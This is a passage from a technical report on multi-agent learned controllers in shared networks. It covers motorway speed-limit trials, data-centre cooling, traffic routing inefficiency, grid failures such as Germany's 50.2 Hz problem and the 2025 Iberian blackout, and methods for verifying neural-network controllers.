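
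Most data centres still have a separate, simple controller for each cooling unit. Zhan and colleagues explain that staff tune these by hand and run them conservatively to prevent overheating. A learned controller could save energy by stopping the units from working against one another. It could also save energy by letting the room run closer to its temperature limit, which would reduce the operating margin. Both could happen without any temperature violations. An operator can tell the two apart by comparing how close the hottest points came to the limit under the old and new controllers.

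The measured saving also depends on how good the old controls were. *Deploying reinforcement learning based economizer optimization at scale*, a paper from Amazon, covers equipment that cools buildings with outside air. This equipment normally uses fixed settings based on the regional climate, which ignore how the particular building behaves. A saving over such settings might reflect their weaknesses more than the new controller's strengths. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that early learned controllers cut cooling costs by low double-digit percentages compared with manually configured systems. It concludes that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

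### Sixty-seven speed signs on one road

The motorway trial is closer to this report's subject because many learned controllers share one network. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes electronic speed signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 34 in one direction and 33 in the other, about half a mile apart. Each sign has its own controller, which selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds. The learned controllers took over on 8 March 2024 and made about 34 million decisions in their first six months.

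Every controller uses the same policy but acts on local information. It receives the speed and density of traffic near its own sign and near the next sign upstream, and the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. The controllers choose in order, starting furthest downstream, a convention that lets each one fit its choice to the one its neighbour has already made.

In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained eight controllers in a traffic simulator, then tested the policy with 34 before putting it on the road. The reward penalised high limits in congested traffic, and favoured slowing traffic smoothly before a queue and setting high limits when the road was clear. They also measured how far real traffic data differed from the simulator's, and found that the policy still worked despite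 the difference.

Several fixed rules constrain the policy's speed limits. A sign can't show a limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream. Other rules keep the posted limit near the actual traffic speed in some situations, enforce each stretch's maximum and prevent a single high limit from appearing between two lower ones. The traffic centre's software then checks the resulting limits again.

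The researchers say that the policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a maximum below 70 mph, where a rule constantly lowers the policy's choice. With all signs included, the share is 81% in one direction and 87% in the other. Even without those signs, it falls to 93% and 86.5% in peak hours, so the rules correct the policy most often when traffic is heavy and its choices matter most.

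To test the warnings, Zhang and colleagues ran the old rule-based program on the same sensor data without showing its speed limits to drivers. A warning was correct if a sign showed 30 mph to a driver whose speed then fell below 30 before the next sign. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned controllers gave a correct warning in 88.6% of such cases, and the old program would have in 74.4%. Both rarely gave false warnings. The learned controllers responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, while the old program took just over two minutes.

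This is a fair test of which program describes the traffic better. It can't show how the traffic would have moved if drivers had seen the old rule's limits, because the old rule never controlled the road during the test.

Zhang and colleagues scored the warnings more carefully than most evaluations do, using data from cameras that track individual vehicles along four miles of the road. The success rate was 88.6% with the camera data and 98.0% with data from the roadside radar that also supplies the controllers. An operator who evaluates a controller using its own sensors can easily overestimate its performance.

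Even so, the evaluation could have missed a poor pattern across the signs. Suppose they had settled on 50 mph along clear stretches. This would not have been a false warning, because only a limit of 30 counts as a warning. The rule that keeps limits near the actual speed wouldn't have corrected it either, since it applies only when a controller chooses 30 or 70. Crashes might even have fallen, as they did among the overcautious cars that Li and colleagues imagined, while journeys took longer. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a pattern, and the reward for high limits on clear roads should discourage it. But their field results don't include travel times, which would reveal it. In their earlier simulations, traffic moved better under the learned controllers than under an older rule.

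It's also unclear how strongly the controllers affect one another. The researchers assumed in training that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though those drivers also slow the cars behind them. If most drivers ignore a limit, it hardly changes the traffic at the next sign. The signs would then be mainly a warning system, and we could learn little from their success about controllers that affect one another more strongly, such as pumps on the same pipe.

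### Did the signs prevent crashes?

The abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, based on a comparison of the year before and the year after electronic speed limits began on the road in June 2023. The comparison counts crashes that caused unusual congestion and separates those near signs showing a reduced limit from those near signs showing the maximum. For the earlier year, the researchers used old sensor data to work out what the signs would have shown. The table's totals are calculated from the researchers' figures.

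| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reduced | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limit at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% figure seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The reasoning is that signs at their maximum limit can't prevent crashes, so the 12% rise near them shows what would have happened without the system. If crashes near reduced limits had also risen by 12%, there would have been 20.7 a month. The actual number was about 24% lower than that.

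The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by between 5% and 6%. Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, a drop that is harder to dismiss. The comparison depends on both kinds of crash following the same trend, which nobody can check from two years of data. Zhang and colleagues call all of these results preliminary.

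The figures are even weaker evidence about learning, because the old rule ran the signs for more than eight months of the "after" year and the learned controllers for only about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. The comparison therefore tests electronic speed limits in general, and any benefit could be due mostly to the old rule.

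### How much delay could better limits remove?

Neither the chiller trials nor the motorway trial compared its controllers with a central benchmark. Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable*, calculated something close to such a benchmark for 5.6 kilometres of the same motorway. They used recordings of ten weekday mornings in November and December 2022, about half a year before the signs began operating.

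Raghavan and colleagues divided the road into 400-metre segments and fitted a standard traffic model to each morning. A single optimiser then chose speed limits that could change every ten seconds to minimise total delay. Traffic was congested on eight of the mornings, and vehicles lost a total of 2,107 hours in the hour studied each day. The best limits the optimiser found would have removed 1,234 of those hours, or 58.5%.

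The 58.5% figure compares the optimiser's limits with a road that had no variable limits, so it doesn't measure how far the learned controllers fall short. They may already provide some of that benefit. The optimiser also had advantages that no real controller has, because it was told how much traffic would arrive and the model's drivers obeyed every limit. On the other hand, it may have missed better limits, so the best possible result in the model could be higher.

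The benchmark also allows actions that the motorway's operators forbid. In Raghavan and colleagues' simulations, good control often slows cars well before a bottleneck so that they don't all arrive at once. Nashville's traffic centre wants speed limits that stay close to the actual speed of traffic, because drivers can understand them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some ways of dissolving traffic waves. A fair benchmark for the learned controllers would have to be limited by the same rule, and the gap might then be much smaller.

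Raghavan and colleagues tested other restrictions on one morning when ideal limits could remove about 65% of the delay. Requiring each limit to stay in place for a minute reduced that share to 61%. Requiring two minutes reduced it to 40%, partly because the optimiser also planned less far ahead in that test. The Nashville signs change every 30 seconds, so their update rate is probably not a serious handicap. The cap on differences between neighbouring segments mattered more. Lowering it from 10 to 1.5 kilometres per hour reduced the removable share by 27 percentage points.

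Two of the mornings show why total delay is a poor guide to the efficiency gap. Vehicles spent a total of 655 hours on the road on the first and 634 on the second, so a traffic manager would have considered them about equally bad. Better limits could have removed 35% of the delay on the first morning and 86% on the second. A before-and-after comparison of travel times would miss this difference because it doesn't measure how much of the delay was avoidable.

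*Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (Logan, Stürmer and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways for local controllers of pumps and valves to cooperate, including multi-agent reinforcement learning. The tests used a generic system, not a working waterworks. The methods used less energy than conventional local control and came close to a central optimum. Saving energy conflicted somewhat with delivering the right flow, so a utility would have to compare both.

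### When the neighbours install one too

Luo and colleagues ran their trials at two separate sites, so neither controller affected the other. Their results can't show what would happen if twenty buildings on the same power cable installed the system. In RAND's simulated grid, a few capable operators did well, but a larger number did not.

Cost savings are especially likely to change as more sites adopt a system. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports an 8% saving in energy costs from a learned controller at one plant, about what others have reported for model-predictive control. A plant that can store cold water can cut its costs by running its chillers when electricity is cheap. One plant doing this hardly affects the local cable, but a hundred could all draw power in the same cheap hour, as the electric-car chargers did. Each plant's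 measurement of its own saving could be correct and still leave out the cost to the network.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe a poor equilibrium among deployed learned controllers. This is only weak evidence that such equilibria are rare, since each chiller plant had a single controller and the motorway evaluation did not measure lost time. Their results also provide little evidence about other uses, such as learned traffic signals or voltage control.

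Existing records may not help much either. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide for electric utilities, that successful AI projects typically start small and use data the organisation already has. That is sensible for forecasting, but when Luo and colleagues used such data for control, the neural networks often learned to ignore many of the settings, because Trane's rules had kept them the same throughout the historical records. The networks' predictions looked accurate as long as nobody changed those settings. If a group of controllers has followed one pattern for years, its records will have the same weakness, because they contain almost nothing about how a different pattern would have performed.

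## Records from conventional systems: measured inefficiency and rule-following devices that failed together

Drivers and simple electrical devices have shared networks for far longer than learned controllers have, so there is more evidence about how they behave together. Road studies estimate how much time people lose when everyone picks their own best route. Official reports on power grids describe devices that worked as configured and still put the whole grid at risk.

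### What drivers lose by choosing their own routes

Road traffic works much like the car chargers in Pigou's example, except that drivers learn from experience which route is quickest. Researchers have estimated the price of anarchy for several real cities.

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) compares selfish and coordinated routing in parts of Boston, London and New York. It models the streets as a network in which each link takes longer to cross as its traffic grows. For a given number of cars, it calculates total travel time when each driver takes their own fastest route and when routes are chosen to minimize the total. The ratio of the first to the second peaked at about 1.3 in Boston and slightly lower in the other two cities. In the model, closing certain streets would shorten the average trip, as in Braess's example. Because the paper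 simulated drivers on real street networks, these ratios are estimates of the delay selfish routing could cause there, not measurements of actual delay.

*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data from sensors that thousands of students in Singapore carried on their journeys to school by car, bus or metro. It estimated an inefficiency ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. Students could usually have saved very little time by taking another available route, and their habits hardly changed from day to day.

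This resembles the pattern that worries people about learned controllers. Almost no student had much to gain by switching alone, yet the group may have spent up to 22% more time travelling than necessary. The real loss was probably smaller, since *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) describes the Singapore figure as an upper estimate and concludes that the true ratio is lower. Such an estimate is too high if it compares real trips with a total that no planner could achieve, such as everyone's travel time on empty roads.

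*Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a follow-up study, converts such ratios into lost working time. The theoretical limit is 4/3 when travel times rise in proportion to traffic and 2.151 when they rise with its fourth power. If Singapore's ratio rose from the first limit to the second, the city would lose about 730,000 more working hours a day. On the same scale, a ratio between 1.11 and 1.22 would mean a loss of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 hours a day.

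The follow-up also cites a reason why real losses may stay well below the theoretical limit. When a game has several equilibria, learners may reach the worst one from only a few starting points, so an average weighted by how many starting points lead to each equilibrium is usually much better than the worst case. But this depends on the game. In the climbing game, learners that began by acting at random settled on a payoff of 7, not 11.

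In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used traffic records from eastern Massachusetts to infer where people were travelling and how drivers weighed the delay on each road. They then used the fitted model to calculate the planner's routes. This let them estimate the gap without following individual drivers. But the method assumes that the recorded traffic resulted from selfish routing. If many drivers avoided a fast road out of habit, the fitted model would wrongly include a dislike of that road, and the planner's routes would be calculated to accommodate it.

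Estimates also differ because the ratio depends heavily on the amount of traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports that in the three cities Youn and colleagues studied, the ratio was 1 in light traffic, rose and fell at intermediate levels, and returned to 1 as traffic became heavy. The gap in Pigou's example also shrinks when demand is low or high. But *When is selfish routing bad?* constructs a simple network in which the ratio stays above 1 however much traffic there is. A utility that looked for an efficiency gap only at its quietest hour could easily miss one that appears every evening.

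### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. In continental Europe this current alternates at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, explains that German rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on low-voltage networks to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, and switching off a few small generators when there was too much power did no harm.

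Over the next few years, Germany installed several hundred thousand larger solar systems with the same setting. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), reports Ecofys's finding that in sunny weather about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could shut down at once if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Continental Europe's fast reserves cover a sudden loss of about 3 GW. A small surplus of power could therefore have become a severe shortage within seconds, even with every inverter following the rules.

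A laboratory test of one inverter would have found nothing wrong. Ecofys found the danger before any blackout by adding up the effect of all the inverters. The certification company DNV uses the case to argue for testing the whole system as well as its components. DNV has a commercial interest in more testing, but its argument is hard to fault here.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German forum that writes technical rules for grids, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed changes, excluding systems of 10 kilowatts (kW) or less, which included most of those on family homes. One proposed remedy was to make inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Another was to keep the abrupt shutdown but set different shutdown frequencies for different types of inverter. If 9 GW of solar power were spread evenly over ten settings, reaching the lowest one would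 remove only 0.9 GW, which the reserves could replace.

A federal ordinance came into force in July 2012 and allowed three years for the retrofit. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed, partly because network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Someone has to reach every inverter, even if changing the setting is simple. According to Clean Energy Wire, German inverters now reduce their output in stages, and new inverters across Europe have had to do so since 2018.

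### A random delay for car chargers

British regulators used a similar remedy for electric-car chargers, but spread them out in time. Many drivers pay less for electricity after a fixed hour, such as midnight, and their chargers would otherwise all start in the same second. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require most new chargers for homes and workplaces to wait for a random period, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their charging rate. The maximum must be adjustable to thirty minutes, and owners can cancel the delay.

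For example, if 100,000 chargers that each draw 7 kW all started at midnight, they would add 700 megawatts (MW) to the grid at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, they would add about 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The chargers don't need to communicate with one another. With this many chargers, chance hardly affects the total, because the number running after five minutes would usually be within a few hundred of 50,000.

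The delay addresses only simultaneous starts. All 700 MW of load is still on by ten past midnight, so the delay doesn't reduce the crowding in Pigou's example, where too many chargers run in the cheap hour. It also helps less on a single street, where several of ten neighbours' chargers may start in the same minute by chance, and the cable soon has to carry all ten anyway.

### Frequency swings on the hour

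Continental Europe's grid has had regular frequency swings for years, in large part because companies have traditionally sold electricity in one-hour blocks. ENTSO-E (2019), the association of European grid operators, explains that generators change output in steps to follow this schedule, while consumption changes gradually.

Suppose demand rises steadily by 4 GW an hour, and generators hold their output at each hour's average demand. Just before eight o'clock, demand is 2 GW above production. At eight, production jumps by 4 GW to 2 GW above demand, so the frequency rises. With quarter-hour blocks, the shortfall and the surplus would each be only 0.5 GW. Real generators take several minutes to change their output, which makes the jump more gradual but doesn't remove it.

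These swings are an example of lost operating margin. Continental Europe's fast reserves respond in proportion to the frequency deviation, and all 3 GW are in use when the deviation reaches 0.2 Hz. A swing of 0.1 Hz therefore uses half of them, even though no power station has failed. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) describes other effects, including unscheduled power flows and weaker damping of oscillations. The Belgian grid operator Elia warned in its *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2020) that high-voltage lines could become overloaded at the change of hour if the problem kept growing.

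In January 2019 one of these swings coincided with a fault. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) reports that measurements on four power lines between Germany and Austria froze, giving incorrect data to the system that balances the German grid. The frequency stayed about 0.03 Hz too low on average, which was a small error by itself, but an evening schedule change then pushed the deviation to nearly 0.2 Hz, where almost no fast reserve was left. Operators restored the frequency without a blackout by using other reserves and cutting supply to French factories that had agreed to such interruptions.

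The official target for frequency quality allows many of the deviations that trading schedules cause. Grid operators meet it if the frequency is more than 0.05 Hz from 50 Hz for at most 15,000 minutes a year. Continental Europe met the target in 2024, with 14,670 minutes, or about ten days (ENTSO-E, 2025). Trading schedules caused only some of those minutes. The grid missed the target in 2023, which ENTSO-E attributed to long-lasting deviations, a separate problem from trading schedules.

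Of the power-grid cases here, the hourly swings look most like an equilibrium. A generator that changed its output gradually would depart from the schedule it had sold and might have to pay for the difference. It would also barely reduce the swing unless many others did the same. Each company therefore has a reason to keep following the schedule, even if all of them would prefer a steadier grid. Grid operators have considered changing the rules that make abrupt changes in output profitable, either by limiting how fast generators may change output or by setting different times for schedule changes.

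### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power when the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel concluded that this was the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high.

Reactive power explains much of what happened. It flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy to customers. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Long transmission lines tend to produce reactive power when lightly loaded.

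In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Investigators traced the first to power electronics in southern Spain. In the second, large parts of the European grid swung against one another. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range.

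At 12:32 large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. At a typical setting, a 500 MW reduction cuts absorption by about 100 megavars, so the voltage rose.

Just before 12:33 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that it had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars, and that the nearby 400-kilovolt (kV) network was at 417.9 kV. The usual European upper limit is 420 kV, so the first large disconnection came while the transmission voltage was normal. Losing that absorption raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants and so removed more absorption. More than 2.5 GW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds.

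The panel's findings about the rules differ by type of equipment. The table combines ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, titled *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with Power Magazine's account of the full report.

| Equipment | What the rules required | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Large wind and solar plants at a fixed power factor | Absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to output | Kept to the proportion, so absorption fell as output fell |
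| Large conventional power stations | Match a reference level of reactive power at least 75% of the time | Several fell short |
| Protection relays at power plants | Keep the plant connected up to a specified voltage | Many settings broke this requirement or suited the grid badly; some relays acted without a delay |
| Solar systems below 1 MW | No requirement to stay connected through high voltage | Many appear to have disconnected |
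| Automatic emergency plans | Disconnect demand when the frequency falls | Worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse |

The large wind and solar plants were thus following their rules when they made the voltage problem worse. They could have adjusted reactive power in response to voltage, but Spanish rules did not require it. Several conventional plants did break a rule, although the panel leaves open whether some had exemptions. That rule was weak because it didn't specify how quickly plants had to respond and carried no financial penalty for falling short.

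The trade publication Digital Substation counted at least ten of the disconnections as breaking applicable requirements. The full number is uncertain because some plant owners had no recordings of what happened. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why those units disconnected because of the missing data.

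The panel also found problems on the grid operator's side. Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage, so they could legally disconnect while the grid was still within its limits.

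The panel blames the combination of these problems, not one company or technology, and assigns no legal responsibility. Accounts written or paid for by the companies involved put more of the blame on others. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* quotes the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which mainly blamed conventional plants for failing to control voltage. A review by the research institute EPRI, paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, described a systemic problem and faulted the grid's heavy reliance on static equipment. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts.

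Standard checks had not revealed the danger. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning showed the grid could survive the loss of any single component. Albustami and Taha explain that the usual check covers line flows and transmission voltages after each possible outage, once the grid has settled. It omits the voltage at relays inside power plants, where the cascade spread. In their simulations, a check that included those relays flagged every event that led to further disconnections.

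Spain had a staffed control room and ran the simulations, but those simulations left out the part of the system that failed. This qualifies the earlier argument that a competent control room would notice a dangerous loss of margin.

The official scale for classifying incidents also had high thresholds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a chapter of the final report, states that the earlier oscillations met none of the scale's criteria for an incident. During the collapse, Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, which didn't count as a voltage violation because the scale requires more than 30 seconds. Operators use the scale to classify events afterwards, not to raise alarms, but a utility that searched its incident records for early warnings would have found none.

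### What would be different if the devices could learn

Engineers or regulators chose the rules that these electrical devices followed, which made the causes of the failures easier to find. Ecofys could read the 50.2 Hz setting in a technical standard and estimate its combined effect from the number of solar panels. A learned controller might have a similar threshold that is not written down anywhere, and thousands of copies from one supplier would all share it. Finding it would require tests at many frequencies and voltages, including some that the grid rarely reaches.

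Learning could also prevent some of these failures. Inverters trained together in a realistic simulator, with a reward that penalised large frequency swings, might learn not to disconnect all at once. The German case therefore doesn't show that learned controllers would do worse than conventional ones.

The 50.2 Hz setting was also a design error rather than an equilibrium. Owners hadn't chosen it for profit, so once technicians had changed it, nobody had a reason to change it back. In the hourly swings, companies follow the schedule because they would lose money by departing from it, so new software alone would not solve the problem. The Iberian blackout had elements of both. Fixed power factors came from the rules, but a plant owner may also have a private reason to set relays cautiously, because the owner pays for damaged equipment while the cost of a blackout falls on others. The panel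 doesn't claim that this was the motive, and at least some voltage-control settings seem to have been manufacturers' defaults.

The road studies are better evidence of equilibria, since drivers adapt to one another and the Singapore students had little to gain by switching. But drivers are people with habits and limited information, and roads differ from power grids, so a utility can't use the 11% to 22% loss measured in Singapore to estimate how much its pumps or batteries might waste.

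Remedies may also last longer in devices that follow fixed rules. A German inverter keeps its new shutdown frequency until somebody changes it. A learned car charger could learn to cancel a random delay, if its software allowed this, because the delay loses it a few minutes of cheap electricity. The delay would work reliably only if it came after the learned controller's choice, in a part of the charger that the controller could not change.

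## Proofs, runtime limits and safety cases: what they assure

Besides placing a fixed rule after a learned controller, engineers can prove properties of a trained network or design controllers that are certain to settle. Most of these methods guarantee that equipment stays within its limits or that behaviour becomes steady. Controllers that fail without a fault already meet both conditions, so such a guarantee helps only if it also bounds the extra cost or the lost margin.

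### Searching for the worst input

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, whereas testing shows only how a network behaves on the inputs tried. It turns the network into equations and inequalities, then searches for the worst case in that range.

This is possible because of how common networks work. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. A neuron is therefore either on or off, and once we fix which neurons are on, the output is a simple linear formula. For example, an invented network with two neurons sets a generator's output in MW from the demand d, which can be anything from 0 to 100 MW:

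output = 50 + 0.6 × max(0, d − 40) − 0.6 × max(0, d − 60).

The generator's limit is 70 MW. A rough check takes the worst value of each term separately and gets 50 + 36 − 0 = 86 MW, which wrongly suggests a violation. Those values can't occur together, because the first neuron contributes 36 MW only when demand is 100 MW, and the second contributes nothing only when demand is 60 MW or less. An exact search checks the on-off combinations of the neurons. The output is 50 MW with both off, at most 62 MW with only the first on, and exactly 62 MW with both on, so no demand in the range can push it over the limit.

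A network with 150 neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations, far too many to try. The solver instead fixes a few neurons at a time and uses rough bounds to discard groups of combinations that can't contain the worst case.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied this method to networks of 150 neurons that set the output of every generator on a grid. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses (a bus is a connection point, often a substation) and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the worst breach of a generator limit in 100,000 sampled cases was 149 MW, but the proven worst case was 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no demand in the range could overload a line.

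The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range of demand, so training a network on a wider range than occurs in service reduces them considerably.

### Proving a limit on extra cost

The same search can look for the demand at which the network's choice is most expensive compared with the cheapest permitted choice. Venzke and colleagues did this by adding to the search the mathematical conditions that the cheapest choice must satisfy. On the five grids with up to 118 buses, the worst extra cost was between 1.6% and 3.8% of the cost at full load. On the 118-bus grid it was 1.6%, although the worst sampled case was 0.2%.

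This is a proven bound on an efficiency gap, measured against the joint optimum. But the search didn't finish within three hours on the 162-bus or 300-bus grid. The percentages also need care: a choice that violates limits can cost less than any choice that stays within them, so a small extra cost is reassuring only if the violations are also small.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) built the grid's physical equations into the training and reported smaller worst-case violations. They also sought a worst-case limit on extra cost.

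Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found a simpler way to include the optimum. The solver maximizes the difference between the cost of the network's choice and the cost of another permitted choice. If the solver can vary that other choice freely, the difference is largest when it is the cheapest one, so the conditions for optimality are unnecessary. On a 1,354-bus grid, this reduced the number of on-off variables from 7,281 to 1,353.

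Even so, Chen and colleagues could solve the 300-bus grid only when total demand varied by no more than 5% either way, and that took almost three hours. Six hours were not enough for a 10% variation, or for any version of the 1,354-bus grid. In that time, with a 20% variation on the larger grid, they had shown only that the worst extra cost, including a charge for overloaded lines, was between about $579,000 and $236 million. A faster method, which repeatedly adjusts demand to increase the extra cost, found most of the bad cases in about a minute. It can expose a poor neural network, but it can't prove that no worse case exists.

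These studies all used a simplified model that treats voltage as constant. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full alternating-current equations on grids of up to 793 buses. They included worst-case violations in the training penalty, then calculated guaranteed upper bounds on the violations that remained. On the largest grid, this reduced the bound on voltage violations from a physically meaningless 53 times nominal voltage to 0.35 times nominal. The worst violation in the test cases was 0.05 times nominal. The bound is valid but still far too loose for an operator, who normally has to keep voltage within about 5% of nominal.

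Giraud and colleagues measured cost only on test cases. The networks scored at least 95.8% on a measure of how close their costs came to a conventional solver's. In one of the two designs, training against worst-case violations lowered this score from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid but raised it from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-bus grid. Stronger guarantees on limits can come with higher costs, but don't always.

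| Study | Power-flow model | Guarantee on limits | Guarantee on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues | Simplified | Exact worst case, up to 300 buses | Exact worst case, up to 118 buses |
| Chen and colleagues | Simplified | Network's design enforces generator limits | Exact worst case, up to 118 buses, or 300 with a narrow range of demand |
| Giraud and colleagues | Full alternating current | Upper bounds, up to 793 buses | None, only test results |

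Each study verified a single network that sets every generator. In principle, the same search could cover ten controllers from ten suppliers, since their equations can all go into one problem. But it would require every supplier's trained network, and the problem would soon become too large to solve. The search would also cover only one moment. Giraud and colleagues leave limits that link one moment to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output, to future work. Batteries and water tanks present the same difficulty, because their levels depend on earlier moments.

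### Certain to settle, but where?

To prove that a controller brings a system to rest at a target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a formula that equals zero at the target, is positive everywhere else and decreases at every step. The system then settles at the target like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how software can check such a formula for a learned controller. The program takes a range of states and calculates a guaranteed bound on how much the formula changes in one step. If the bound is inconclusive, the program splits the range and calculates a bound for each piece, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It can also search for the sequence of actions that minimises a chosen objective and calculate a guaranteed lower bound on that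 objective. This could supply a central benchmark for a small system, but the calculation is separate from the proof that the system settles.

Engineers can also restrict the controller's form so that any version training produces will settle. Jie Feng and colleagues did this for local voltage control in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (2024). Each controller measures only its own voltage and adjusts the reactive power of one inverter. The structure of its neural network forces it to respond in the right direction, and more strongly to a larger deviation. Feng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of the distribution line, voltages then return to the permitted band.

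The controller can settle at many points within the band, and some waste more energy than others. Suppose a controller changes its inverter's reactive power only while the voltage is more than 5% from nominal. At the far end of a street, absorbing 100 kilovars lowers the voltage by 2%. Midday sun would push the voltage to 8% above nominal, so the controller increases absorption to 150 kilovars, which brings the voltage down to 5% above nominal. By evening the voltage would be exactly nominal without any help. With the inverter still absorbing 150 kilovars, it is 3% low, which is inside the band, so the controller makes no change. The inverter keeps absorbing reactive power all night, and the extra current wastes energy in the wires.

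The controller has behaved exactly as proved. A penalty for wasted energy wouldn't help either, because this form of controller can't act inside the band. The remedy is to include operating cost in the controller's design. *Bridging Transient and Steady-State Performance in Voltage Control* (Feng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a second component that moves each inverter towards a lower long-term operating cost. It proves that the system settles at the optimum if the cost function has a suitable form.

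Proofs about learning can have a similar weakness. In *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a team of controllers alongside an opponent that disables team members at the most damaging moments. They prove that learning converges to an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome, as it did for the pair stuck at 7 in the climbing game.

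Their main theorem guarantees more, because it covers a version that stores a value for every joint action and chooses the best one. But the system they describe building uses QMIX, which can't represent every table of joint results, as the maintenance study showed. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's proof covers the program on offer or an idealised version of it. Mguni and colleagues also warn that too much training against faults makes controllers overcautious and can reduce performance unnecessarily, so protection against breakdowns could itself create an efficiency gap.

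### Keeping learning inside a safe region

The two charging companies from the Pigou example can illustrate how to check one of Czechowski and Oliehoek's trapping regions, which learning can't leave. Let a and b be the loads that the first and second companies put in the early hour, so the price there is a + b. If the first company learns by small steps that lower its own bill, it raises a whenever 1 − 2a − b is positive and lowers a whenever that expression is negative. The second company adjusts b in the same way, using 1 − 2b − a.

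Suppose the cable can carry an early load of 0.9, so the operator wants both a and b to stay between 0.20 and 0.45. At a = 0.20, the expression is at least 0.15 for every permitted b, so a rises. At a = 0.45, it is at most −0.10, so a falls. The same holds for b. If a and b start in this range, they therefore stay in it as the controllers learn, and the early load stays within the cable's limit.

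The square contains both the joint optimum and the equilibrium. At the joint optimum, each company puts 0.25 in the early hour and the total bill is 0.75. The companies' learning leads instead to the equilibrium, where each puts in a third and the total bill is 0.78.

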